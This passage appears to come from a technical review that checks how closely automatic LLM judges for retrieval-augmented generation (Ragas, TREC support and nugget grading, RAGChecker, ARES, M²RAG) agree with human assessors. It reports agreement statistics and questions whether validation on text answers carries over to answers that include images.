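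The context relevance pairs should also have been easy, because padding increases the total number of sentences. Suppose the judge extracts four of the ten sentences in the original context, for a score of 0.4, and the padded version has 20 sentences. If the judge extracts the same four again, it would prefer the padded version only if it also extracted more than four of the ten added sentences. Yet Ragas disagreed with people on about 30% of pairs. Es and colleagues observed that ChatGPT often struggled to select the crucial sentences, especially from longer contexts.

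The answer relevance pairs were probably harder, because an incomplete answer may be missing only a clause from the complete one. Es and colleagues attribute most of the lower agreement to such subtle differences.

WikiEval also tests only whether a metric puts two items in the right order. But developers often read the score itself, taking 0.9 to mean that the context supports nine out of ten claims, and a pairwise test can't show whether they're right.

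### Later tests against people

Li and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with newer judges. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Ragas got 0.98 if ties counted as correct, 0.94 if they counted as half and 0.90 if they counted as wrong. So it gave both answers the same score in about 8% of pairs. Ties can happen easily with short answers, since an answer with only one statement scores either 0 or 1. When ties counted as wrong, Ragas with GPT-4o did no better than ROUGE-L.

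The same experiment included ARES and TruLens, which have the judge assess an answer directly instead of splitting it into claims. With GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half, ARES scored 0.96 and TruLens 0.94. In 2023, splitting the answer had beaten a direct score by 23 points. That advantage may have come largely from the earlier model being weaker, at least on pairs as easy as these. Li and colleagues' own trained judge, which has only 7 billion parameters, scored 0.99.

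With so many methods above 0.9, WikiEval is no longer much use for telling judges apart. Li and colleagues also used a harder set of 280 pairs from RAGChecker, another framework, built to compare methods of this kind. Both answers in each pair came from working RAG systems, with neither made worse on purpose. People rated how much better one answer was than the other, and Li and colleagues compared these ratings with automatic scores for correctness.

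The Ragas metric tested and ROUGE-L each had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human judgments. The best method, a prompt that Li and colleagues designed for a model with 72 billion parameters, reached only 0.48. The set measures correctness against a known answer, and this Ragas metric relied on embeddings, so the results aren't evidence against the faithfulness metric. But they suggest that a metric's agreement with people on deliberately spoiled answers poorly predicts its agreement on the differences developers usually face.

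In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested single judgements instead of pairs. They rewrote four of the library's metrics in the statistical programming language R and built question-answering systems for an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Each system answered 30 questions, retrieving five chunks for each. Two annotators independently graded the same statements and chunks that the judge, gpt-4o-mini, graded.

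For faithfulness, the annotators and the judge decided whether the context supported each of 383 statements. For context precision, a newer Ragas metric, they decided whether each of 450 chunks was useful. The table gives raw agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. The judge's figures are averages over the two annotators.

| | Between the two people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, anatomy | 95.4% (0.60) | 90.1% (0.26) |
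| Faithfulness, policy brief | 95.4% (0.62) | 93.1% (−0.01) |
| Faithfulness, *Alice* | 96.1% (0.75) | 90.3% (0.30) |
| Context precision, anatomy | 96.7% (0.93) | 83.7% (0.66) |
| Context precision, policy brief | 97.3% (0.93) | 80.7% (0.59) |
| Context precision, *Alice* | 95.3% (0.89) | 87.7% (0.72) |

The judge seems better at faithfulness than at context precision when measured by raw agreement, but worse when measured by kappa. Kappa is the better measure here because the context supported nearly all the statements. The published agreement figures imply that the annotators marked an average of about 6% of statements as unsupported for the textbook and the policy brief, and about 8% for *Alice*. A judge that passed every statement would therefore have agreed with them about 94% of the time for the first two texts and 92% for *Alice*, slightly more often than the real judge did in each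 experiment.

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as strong to very strong, based partly on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently and stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. AC1 for faithfulness on the policy brief was 0.93, but a judge that passed everything would also have scored about 0.93. Rehman and colleagues also note that the judge and the annotators seldom flagged the same statements. A faithfulness metric is meant to find unsupported statements, so this study offers little support for using gpt-4o-mini to do it.

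The results for context precision are more informative because both labels were common. The judge's agreement with the annotators was clearly better than chance but well below the two annotators' agreement with each other. The judge was also somewhat lenient, giving a higher average score than the annotators in all three experiments.

Answer relevance was hard to test on these systems. The annotators rated every answer about the textbook and the policy brief as fully relevant, but the judge's scores counted as fully relevant for only 90% of the textbook answers and 80% of the policy brief answers. On *Alice*, the annotators marked down a few answers, and the judge marked down different ones.

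The study has other limits. The annotators graded statements that the judge had extracted from the answers, so the test doesn't cover extraction mistakes. The same model wrote and graded the answers. All 90 questions were answerable from the documents, which helps explain why there were so few bad answers. A better test of faithfulness would need many more unsupported statements.

### How the library has changed

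Developers who use Ragas today may not be using the metrics from the paper. The library now has more than 20 metrics, and some work differently from the paper's metrics of the same name.

Faithfulness has changed least. Ragas' *Faithfulness* still defines it as the ratio of supported claims to all claims. It also offers an alternative way to check the claims, using HHEM-2.1-Open, a small open model that the company Vectara trained to detect unsupported text.

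Answer relevance is still the average similarity between the original question and questions generated from the answer, three by default. But the current prompt also has the judge flag noncommittal answers such as "I don't know", which the paper's formula doesn't treat separately. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a toolkit that copied the prompt from Ragas, the score becomes 0 if the judge flags every generation. This penalises a system that correctly reports that its context doesn't contain the answer. Such a reply also contains no factual statements for the faithfulness metric to check. Rehman and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their study for these reasons.

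To measure context relevance, Ragas now has the judge rate the whole context as 0, 1 or 2 in response to each of two prompts, then divides the ratings by 2 and averages them. The developers explain in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* that this method replaced sentence extraction, and they consider it more efficient and less prone to errors over where sentences begin and end.

The old formula counted superfluous sentences, whereas the new version rates only the overall relevance of the material. The new version resembles the 0-to-10 score that Es and colleagues used as a baseline, though with a different scale and prompts. The agreement of 0.70 on WikiEval was measured with the old method. Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4*, a guide to a recent version, still describes context relevance as the percentage of the retrieved context that is relevant.

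Context precision, which Rehman and colleagues tested, isn't in the Ragas paper. It measures whether the retriever puts useful chunks near the top of the list. The judge marks each chunk as useful or not. For each useful chunk, the metric takes all the chunks from the top of the list down to that one and calculates what share of them are useful. The score is the average of these shares.

If the retriever returns five chunks and only the first and third are useful, the share of useful chunks is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third. Context precision is the average of the two, (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. Adding 20 useless chunks at the bottom would leave the score at 0.83, although the proportion of useful chunks would drop from 40% to 8%. The paper's context relevance would fall sharply, so context precision can't replace it. In an example from Ragas' *Context Precision*, the question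 is where the Eiffel Tower is, and one of two retrieved chunks is about the Brandenburg Gate. The score is 1 if the irrelevant chunk comes second and 0.5 if it comes first.

The library can measure a chunk's usefulness against either a reference answer or the system's own answer. Using the system's own answer requires no reference, but an irrelevant chunk that led to a wrong answer may then count as useful because it matches that answer.

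Users can also rewrite the prompts, for instance to make the faithfulness judge stricter or to add medical examples. According to the migration guide, such examples raise accuracy by 10–20%. Two teams that both report "Ragas faithfulness" may therefore have used different instructions as well as different judges, and a test of one setup may not apply to the other.

The Ragas library now has metrics for images too, and they differ even more from those in the paper. In *Multi modal faithfulness*, the judge receives the answer and the context, which can include pictures, and gives the whole answer a single score of 0 or 1. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim would score 0.9 under the original formula but should score 0 here. The documentation's example of an unfaithful answer is "Cats are cute", judged against a photograph of a Tesla.

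In Ragas' *Multi modal relevance*, an answer counts as relevant if it aligns with the text or images in the context. The original metric compared the answer only with the question. WikiEval contains no images and was not used to test Ragas' multimodal metrics, so its results are not evidence that those metrics work. Some image benchmarks nonetheless cite Ragas in support of their own metrics.

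## Larger human tests of text judges

WikiEval covers only 50 questions, and its makers deliberately worsened half of the material. Stronger evidence comes from studies in which people graded the output of many working systems. The largest are part of TREC, where assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grade answers from dozens of research groups. In these studies, language-model judges ranked systems much as people did, but they often disagreed with people about individual sentences, passages and answers.

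### Support for cited sentences

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 submissions from research groups. The 36 questions came from recent Bing searches and called for long answers. An assessor read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, then labelled the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none. GPT-4o received the same sentence, passage and options, and returned only a label.

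Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but checking them all would have cost too much, so the evaluation covered only the first. A sentence counted as unsupported if its first citation didn't back it, even if its second did.

For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch and produced 6,742 labels. The table shows the percentage of labels in each combination.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
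|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

GPT-4o and the assessors assigned the same label 56% of the time. Chance would have produced about 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o assigned a higher support label than the assessors in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. It assigned "no support" 1,211 times, compared with 2,338 times for the assessors.

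GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on only about 40% of the citations they labeled "no support". It labeled 44% of them "partial support" and 17% "full support". If the assessors were right, a developer who used GPT-4o's "no support" label to remove bad citations would miss about 60% of the unsupported ones.

But the assessors weren't always right. Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases in which GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, about 15 per question, and had another person label them from scratch. For the 22 questions above, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the disputed cases and with the original assessor in 31%. The person's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessor.

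Some of the human mistakes were oversights. In one case, a passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, and the assessor chose "no support" for a sentence that gave the same ages. Assessors tended to miss facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. They sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists, overlooking the ends of sentences, and choosing "partial support" when the passage only shared a theme with the sentence.

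This doesn't establish that GPT-4o was more accurate than the assessors. The comparison depends on one extra person, who disagreed with GPT-4o in about half of the disputed cases. That person was also lenient, choosing "full support" half the time, whereas the first assessors had chosen "no support" in 47% of these cases. Someone this lenient would tend to agree with the more lenient grader, regardless of which grader was right.

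The 537 cases give a rough upper limit on how often people agree at this task. If the extra person had accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, this person would have matched the assessors on about 70% of all labels (the 56% they shared, plus 31% of the remaining 44%) and GPT-4o on about 78%. The true figures are probably lower, since two people rarely agree on everything. GPT-4o's 56% agreement with the assessors therefore looks less poor than it would if people agreed nearly all the time.

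Thakur and colleagues also had another model, Llama 3.1 405B, label the disputed cases. For the questions graded from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. However, both models chose "partial support" about half the time. If language models share this tendency, the agreement between these two is weak evidence that either is correct.

### When people see the judge's answer first

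For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They produced 4,165 labels, and agreement rose to 72%, with a kappa of about 0.57. GPT-4o's mix of labels was similar for both sets of questions, so the second set probably wasn't much easier.

Seeing the label may have helped the assessors, perhaps by prompting them to look again for a line they had missed. It may also have made them reluctant to disagree with it (anchoring). We can't separate these effects because the two conditions used different questions, so nobody graded the same sentences with and without the label. When the extra person looked at disputed cases from these 14 questions, they agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the assessors (0.07), so the assessors' edits weren't reliably improvements.

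The 56% is therefore the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and a person agree when they label independently. The 72% measures how often people leave GPT-4o's labels unchanged, which helps in planning a grading project but is weaker evidence about the judge.

### From sentences to systems

Thakur and colleagues scored a whole answer by giving each sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the average over sentences that have a citation, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation has a precision of 1.5/2, or 0.75, and a recall of 1.5/3, or 0.5.

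GPT-4o's ranking of the submissions had a tau above 0.79 with the human ranking on both measures and in both conditions, so it put about nine out of ten pairs of submissions in the same order as people did. Precision is a better test of agreement than recall, because every grader gives sentences without citations a recall score of zero. Two graders' recall scores would therefore be somewhat similar even if they disagreed about every citation.

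GPT-4o could do this well because its lenient grading raised most systems' scores together. That isn't guaranteed, as the 2025 evaluation shows. Upadhyay and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, check citations for 17 questions that NIST's assessors also graded. They found that the two rankings matched closely, and they consider the model a reliable substitute for people when ranking systems. But it scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did, with an average weighted precision of about 0.58 against their 0.44.

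The increase in scores also varied between systems. One system scored 0.57 with the assessors and 0.63 with GPT-OSS 120B, while another rose from 0.49 to 0.80. A developer relying on the judge to choose between them would therefore have picked the second system, although the assessors scored the first higher. With only 17 questions, some of this difference could be chance.

### Nuggets and missing facts

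Checking citations can't reveal what an answer leaves out, so even a perfectly supported answer can be of little use. In 2025, the submission with the highest human score for support, at 0.84, fully covered only 6% of the vital facts, the lowest share among the 20 submissions that assessors checked for facts by hand.

Nugget grading is meant to catch this. For the 2024 evaluation, Pradeep and colleagues automated both writing the nuggets and checking answers against them. A language model first labels passages by relevance. GPT-4o then goes through the relevant ones, building and revising a list of at most 30 facts, each up to 12 words long. It labels each fact "vital" or "okay", and the 20 most important stay on the list.

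To grade an answer, GPT-4o takes up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer contains each one fully, partly or not at all. The main score is strict:

vital score = vital nuggets that the answer fully contains / all vital nuggets

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Four of the vital nuggets were that the rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans, waged wars to capture more, exchanged captives for firearms, and were crucial to the scale of the trade. GPT-4o found the first and last nuggets in one answer, found only a partial match for the one about firearms, and didn't find the one about wars. The answer would score 2/4, or 0.5, on these four nuggets because a partial match scores zero.

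Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with two kinds of human grading. For 36 questions, assessors edited a draft list from GPT-4o, which took about an hour per question. For another 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours. In both cases, the assessor who prepared the list then checked the answers without seeing GPT-4o's decisions.

The fully automatic method's ranking of the 45 submissions had a tau of 0.887 for vital nuggets and 0.901 for all nuggets against the ranking from edited lists, but only 0.727 and 0.758 against the ranking from lists that people wrote themselves. Part of this drop comes from having fewer questions, since tau was 0.826 and 0.838 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited lists. The rest may be another case of anchoring, because an assessor who starts from GPT-4o's list will probably finish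 with something like it. The comparison using human-written lists is therefore the fairer one between fully automatic and fully human grading, although it rests on only 20 questions.

Agreement on single questions was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the answers to each question separately, the average tau was between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the type of list and score. When they pooled all the answers to all the questions, tau was between 0.297 and 0.438.

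Much of the disagreement seems to be about which facts belong on the list. When GPT-4o checked answers against the lists that people had edited, instead of its own, the average tau on single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662 for vital nuggets, and the pooled tau rose from 0.328 to 0.599. Having people prepare the lists and a model check the answers may therefore be a good compromise, since each question needs only one list but every system's answer has to be checked.

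### How strict the judge is

GPT-4o scored citations higher than people did, but nuggets lower. With the edited lists, it labelled 27.2% of nuggets as full matches, while assessors labelled 35.6% that way. Both differences are probably because GPT-4o overuses the middle label. It often rated a sentence as partially supported, which earns half a point, when assessors found no support. It also often labelled nuggets as partial matches, which earn nothing, when assessors found full matches. GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of nuggets as partial matches, compared with 6.6% for assessors.

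In 2025 the difference was in the opposite direction. For 22 questions, Upadhyay and colleagues had human assessors and GPT-4.1 check answers from 20 submissions against the same edited lists. GPT-4.1 gave every submission a higher vital score than the assessors did, averaging 0.34 compared with their 0.25. Adjusting automatic scores upwards based on the 2024 results would therefore have made the 2025 scores less accurate.

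The automatic and human rankings agreed more closely than the scores did. For these 20 submissions, the published averages imply a tau of about 0.8 between fully automatic grading and human checking of the edited lists. The test was demanding in some ways, because the questions were several sentences long and covered many topics, such as how sport affects society, what athletes earn and how equipment is changing. Four models proposed nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged them.

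### Newer nuggets and closer competitors

When nuggets are written as statements, a fact that sources express in different ways can count twice. For example, one page might give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, and these could become two nuggets. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead have a model write nuggets as questions with one or more acceptable answers, so the two heights count once, as answers to the same question. The method also records whether an answer must include all the listed items or just one, then keeps the 20 most important questions.

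Li and colleagues tested their method on two TREC tasks in which systems wrote English reports from sources in several languages. Its rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.734 with rankings based on nuggets that people wrote. Tau was only 0.505 against fully manual grading, in which people also matched the nuggets to the reports, so about three in four pairs of systems were in the same order. These figures suggest that the 2024 results won't necessarily carry over to other text tasks. They don't show that automatic nuggets have got worse, because the tasks and source documents differ from those behind the GPT-4o results.

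A high correlation across all systems can also hide disagreement about how to rank the best ones. Li and colleagues cite Clarke and Dietz's reanalysis of a comparison between manual and automatic assessment of 75 systems. Tau was 0.89 for all 75 systems but only 0.51 for the best 20. Li and colleagues report that their own results stayed nearly the same on a subset of high-priority systems, so the problem isn't universal. But developers are usually choosing between two good systems, and a tau calculated over all entrants may overstate how reliable a judge is for that choice.

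The evaluation may also become circular if the same model writes the nuggets and the reports, because systems can then be tuned to raise the judge's scores. Li and colleagues found that their method resisted one attack of this kind when they tied the nuggets closely to the source documents and used a different family of models.

### Labels for retrieved passages

Judges did worst when grading single passages. In 2025, TREC set a separate task of grading passages from 0 to 4, mainly by how many parts of a long question they cover. Research groups submitted automatic labels for 22 questions, and Upadhyay and colleagues compared these with labels from NIST's assessors.

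The best submissions had an agreement of 0.30 to 0.34, but this may not be the share of identical grades. Upadhyay and colleagues describe counting pairwise agreements, ties and disagreements, and they report the figure even for some submissions that didn't use the 0-to-4 scale. Kappa is easier to interpret because they calculated it only for labels on the same scale. The highest kappa was 0.21, for GPT-OSS 120B. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.15 and GPT-5 reached 0.10, so agreement was low even for newer and stronger models.

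Unweighted kappa is a harsh measure for a five-point scale because it gives no credit for near misses. People may also disagree a lot about whether a passage covers part of a question in enough detail. Without a second set of human labels for the same passages, the results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of the task.

Even so, automatic labels ranked search systems well. Upadhyay and colleagues combined the labels of several models and used them to score 46 submissions on the first 30 passages each retrieved. The automatic and human labels agreed on which submissions came first and second and which four came last. The top submission scored 0.68 with the automatic labels and 0.69 with the human ones. As with citations and nuggets, errors on single items mostly averaged out.

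### Claims checked against a known answer

TREC's support and nugget scores each cover one aspect of quality. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, set out to measure overall quality by comparing an answer's claims with those of a reference answer. A language model, Llama 3 70B, splits both texts into claims and checks each claim against the other text. This gives three scores:

precision = answer claims that the reference supports / all answer claims

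recall = reference claims that the answer supports / all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer for making a paper aeroplane has four steps. A system's answer makes five claims, three of which match the reference, and covers three of the four steps. Precision is 3/5 (0.6), recall is 3/4 (0.75), and F1 is about 0.67.

The same method can help locate errors. If a claim isn't in the reference but appears in a retrieved passage, the generator probably took it from there. If it appears in neither, RAGChecker counts it as a hallucination. In tests of a system built on GPT-4 and a strong retriever, 93% of claims were faithful to the retrieved passages, but only 62% matched the reference. Most of the claims that didn't match came from passages that also contained useful information. Some of these claims may well have been true, since a reference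 answer can't include every correct detail.

To compare the automatic scores with human ratings, Ru and colleagues built eight systems from two retrievers and four generators. They compared every pair of systems once in each of ten subject areas, such as finance and biomedicine, which gave 280 pairs of answers. Two annotators rated each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality on a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The table shows the Pearson correlation between the difference in human ratings and the difference in automatic scores.

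| | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Best Ragas metric | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Best ARES metric | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

RAGChecker outperformed the alternatives on overall quality. With 280 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with human judgments is roughly 0.54 to 0.69, compared with 0.39 to 0.57 for the best Ragas metric. RAGChecker's lead was less consistent on other criteria. On completeness, the same Ragas metric had a slightly higher Spearman correlation, 0.61 compared with 0.58 for RAGChecker.

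RAGChecker is probably further from a perfect judge than its gap to the human figures suggests. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.70 and their errors are independent, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at about 0.84. RAGChecker's 0.62 is well below that, and its 0.50 for correctness is lower still.

The table is less informative about Ragas and ARES than it appears. The best Ragas metric compares embeddings and doesn't use a judge. Ragas faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.08 with overall preference, but it isn't meant to predict which answer people prefer. By RAGChecker's own measure, all eight systems were between 88% and 96% faithful on average, so faithfulness probably had little influence on people's choices. The table is also a limited test of ARES, whose best metric in this test measured answer relevance without using the reference.

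The human ratings weren't fully independent either. The annotators were instructed to refer to a GPT-4 critique, shown next to each answer, that compared the answer with the reference. This made a hard task easier, but it may also have raised agreement between the two annotators, who read the same critiques, and favoured metrics that use the reference in a similar way. For most subject areas, GPT-4 had also expanded the short reference answers into longer ones.

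### Mock systems

In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) trained small judges for each collection of documents. A language model writes questions and answers based on the passages. For bad examples, ARES pairs questions with the wrong passages or answers, or has the model write an answer that contradicts the passage. It then trains one judge for each quality: context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. Finally, ARES uses a few hundred human labels to correct the judges' average scores through a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

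Testing such judges requires many systems of known quality, which are hard to find. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore made mock systems out of existing datasets. They mixed correct passages and answers with wrong ones taken from the same Wikipedia article or from a random one. Each dataset provided nine mock systems, which were right between 70% and 90% of the time, in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Because they had chosen these percentages, they knew the correct ranking of the systems.

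ARES recovered that order well. Across six datasets, tau was between 0.83 and 1.0 for context relevance and between 0.78 and 1.0 for answer relevance. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.94 means one pair is reversed and 0.78 means four are.

This is weaker evidence than a test on real outputs, partly because the wrong answers are too easy to spot. An answer to another question seldom resembles a language model's mistakes, which are usually on topic but wrong in a detail.

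The design also removes the main danger in ranking systems, which is that the judge may be biased towards some of them, because all nine mock systems draw on the same kinds of right and wrong examples. Given enough answers, even a poor judge that passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would rank all nine correctly. Real systems differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, and a judge may be much better at catching some kinds than others.

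For example, in the same experiment, Ragas correctly labelled only 17.2% of single passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several sources. Yet its ranking of the nine mock systems had a tau of 0.94.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ranked ten real systems, with an average tau of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. But an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected answer from the dataset, without any human grading. This check is reasonable for short factual questions but not for long explanations.

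The test of faithfulness did use human labels, which came from AIS, a collection of generated text that people had checked against its sources. ARES estimated the share of faithful answers to within 2.5 percentage points on both datasets tested, using 200 human labels for each. Its judge labeled individual answers correctly 62.5% of the time for conversations about Wikipedia topics and 84.0% of the time for news. In the news dataset, 85.9% of the answers had the same label, so always choosing that label would have been slightly more accurate than the judge. The overall estimates were probably accurate largely because of the human labels.

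The trained judges also performed poorly on some unfamiliar material. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a judge on Natural Questions, a set of English questions with answers in Wikipedia. It still worked on other English question sets, but tau fell to 0.33 on other languages, 0.28 on computer code and 0.38 on extracting names and other entities.

Some researchers validate judges without comparing them with people. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, trained judges to give more consistent verdicts and measured how often they agreed with GLM-4-plus, a stronger model. This can show that a small judge has come to resemble a large one, but not that either agrees with people, and models may share tendencies, as GPT-4o and Llama did on citations.

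### Results by quality

The table lists the main results for written answers based on written sources. Percentages, kappas and correlations can't be compared directly, so the rows can't be used to rank the judges on a single scale.

| Quality | Level | Agreement | Judge | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pairs of answers | 95% | GPT-3.5 | WikiEval, with one answer in each pair written without the source |
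| Faithfulness | Single statements | Kappa −0.01 to 0.30 | GPT-4o mini | 383 statements from the three systems in *ragR* |
| Faithfulness | Single answers | 62.5% and 84.0% | Small trained model | Two AIS datasets, tested by Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Support | Single sentences | 56%, kappa about 0.33 | GPT-4o | 6,742 labels from TREC 2024 |
| Support | Systems | Tau above 0.79 | GPT-4o | 45 submissions to TREC 2024 |
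| Nugget coverage | Answers to single questions | Average tau 0.36 to 0.54 | GPT-4o | 45 submissions to TREC 2024 |
| Nugget coverage | Systems | Tau 0.73 to 0.90 | GPT-4o | 45 submissions to TREC 2024 |
| Nugget coverage | Systems | Tau about 0.8 | GPT-4.1 and others | 20 submissions to TREC 2025 |
| Passage relevance | Single passages | Kappa at most 0.21 | GPT-OSS 120B | 22 questions from TREC 2025 |
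| Answer relevance | Pairs of answers | 78% | GPT-3.5 | WikiEval, with one answer in each pair deliberately incomplete |
| Answer relevance | Mock systems | Tau 0.78 to 1.0 with the known order | Small trained model | Right and wrong examples mixed by Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Overall quality | Pairs of answers | Pearson 0.62, against 0.70 between people | Llama 3 70B | 280 pairs from the eight systems of Ru and colleagues |

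## The argument that validation on text carries over to answers with images

Some researchers who build benchmarks for answers with images rely on earlier studies of text judges to justify how they grade the text, instead of running their own human tests. For M²RAG, the benchmark behind the paper aeroplane example, Ma and colleagues compared three image metrics with human scores but none of their four text metrics. They describe the text metrics' reliability as "proven in RAG scenarios", citing Es and colleagues. But Es and colleagues had tested only one of the four, faithfulness, which also loses the most reliability when a judge can't see the images.

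### How M²RAG grades an answer

In M²RAG, a system answers a question with text and pictures taken from web pages. Ma and colleagues released the first version in November 2024, with 200 questions and no human test of any metric. They called prompting GPT-4o the most reliable automatic way to grade such open-ended answers, citing Ragas and two studies of metrics for generated images. The revised version has 1,000 questions, 100 on each of ten topics such as health and sport, and adds a human test of the image metrics. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Multi-Modal Contexts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name M²RAG for a different benchmark, whose tasks include captioning images and checking facts.

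The questions come from the same Reddit forum that Krishna and colleagues used. GPT-4o first removed questions that needed only a simple answer, then those that pictures wouldn't help answer. For each remaining question, the researchers collected an average of about ten web pages, 12 pictures from those pages and three more from an image search.

Systems can write their answers in two ways. In the single-stage strategy, a model writes the text and places the pictures in one step. In the multi-stage strategy, it writes the text first, chooses where pictures would help, and then rewrites each part to refer to the pictures placed there.

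Each answer gets eight scores, and the overall score is their average. Fluency covers grammar, logical flow and formatting. Relevance measures how closely the text keeps to the question, context precision measures how useful the retrieved material is, and faithfulness measures how well that material supports the text. The other four scores concern the images. Coherence measures whether each image fits the text around it, helpfulness measures whether it helps the reader, reference measures whether the text mentions it properly, and recall measures whether the answer includes the important images.

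### The five premises

Ma and colleagues don't spell out why a study of text should settle the matter for M²RAG. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. Es and colleagues showed that the Ragas metrics agree with people.
2. M²RAG uses the metrics that they tested.
3. M²RAG's judge is at least as good as theirs.
4. M²RAG's answers and sources resemble the ones in their test.
5. A judge can grade the text of an answer without the pictures.

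If all five premises were true, checking the text metrics against human judgments again would waste money. The premise about agreement is partly true. Ragas agreed well with people on faithfulness, though the pairs were easy, and less well on the other two qualities. So "proven" is too strong even for text answers based on text sources.

WikiEval's pairwise test is also a poor match for M²RAG, which scores each answer and averages the scores. Ma and colleagues consider pairwise ranking more suitable for judging overall performance, because their questions have no single best answer, but they decided against it because of the cost.

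### Which metrics M²RAG uses

Faithfulness is the closest match. Ma and colleagues ran it through the library, where Ragas has kept the original definition.

M²RAG also used the Ragas library to measure context precision, although the 2023 Ragas paper had tested context relevance instead. Since M²RAG has no reference answers, Ragas would compare each retrieved chunk with the system's own answer, so the score depends on both the answer and the retrieved material.

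This probably explains why context precision varies between systems in M²RAG even though they all draw on the same retrieved material. Among multimodal models using the single-stage strategy, it ranged from 73.0 for Llama 3.2 11B to 95.2 for GPT-4o. A metric that graded only retrieval should give them all about the same score, but a weak answer that uses little of the material can make useful chunks look as if they didn't help.

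To measure relevance, Ragas has a judge reconstruct the question from the answer. In M²RAG, Ma and colleagues instead give GPT-4o the question and the text and ask for a score from 0 to 10 with a brief explanation. When Es and colleagues tested a 0-to-10 score for answer relevance, it did about as well as guessing. M²RAG's score may well do better, since it uses a newer judge and a different prompt, but the test by Es and colleagues is no evidence that it does.

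The two metrics also define relevance differently. Es and colleagues wanted to penalise incomplete answers. The M²RAG prompt doesn't mention completeness and reserves its top score for text that stays on the question, so instructions that covered only the first two folds of a paper aeroplane could score 10.

Ragas has no measure of fluency, although Ma and colleagues cite the Ragas paper for it. In that paper, Es and colleagues mention fluency only as an example of a quality that another group's method could score. A model like GPT-4o can probably recognise clumsy or ungrammatical text, but their study did not establish this.

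### A better judge with harder material

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the two Ragas metrics and GPT-4o for the rest. Both are generally stronger than the GPT-3.5 model in the original test, but GPT-4o-mini may still not be good enough. In tests by Rehman and colleagues, it was poor at finding unsupported statements, though better at deciding whether retrieved chunks were useful.

The material is also much harder. The introduction of one Wikipedia page was enough to answer each WikiEval question. An M²RAG system works from about ten web pages, and Ma and colleagues keep up to 20 passages from each. A language model rated the passages' relevance to the question at an average of 1.5 out of 10.

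The answers are also long. In the first version of M²RAG by Ma and colleagues, single-stage answers from GPT-4o averaged 767 tokens, or very roughly 550 to 600 words, when the model was given written descriptions of the pictures. A faithfulness judge has to split each answer into claims and check every claim against the retrieved passages. The two Ragas metrics took so long to run that Ma and colleagues left out the text metrics when they selected examples for training smaller models.

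The most important difference is how the researchers chose the questions. For M²RAG, Ma and colleagues removed questions that text alone could answer well. Ragas was tested on WikiEval, which consists entirely of text answers to questions about text, the kind of case that M²RAG's filter was designed to exclude.

### What happens to the source pictures

Ma and colleagues don't say whether their faithfulness judge received the source pictures, written descriptions of them, or neither.

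Unless some answers went ungraded, M²RAG probably used the ordinary text version of Ragas's faithfulness metric, not the multimodal one. The multimodal version gives each answer only 0 or 1, so over the 200 questions in M²RAG's main comparison, the average on a 100-point scale would be a multiple of 0.5, such as 88.5 or 89.0. GPT-4o's score was 88.8, and many of the other scores aren't multiples of 0.5 either.

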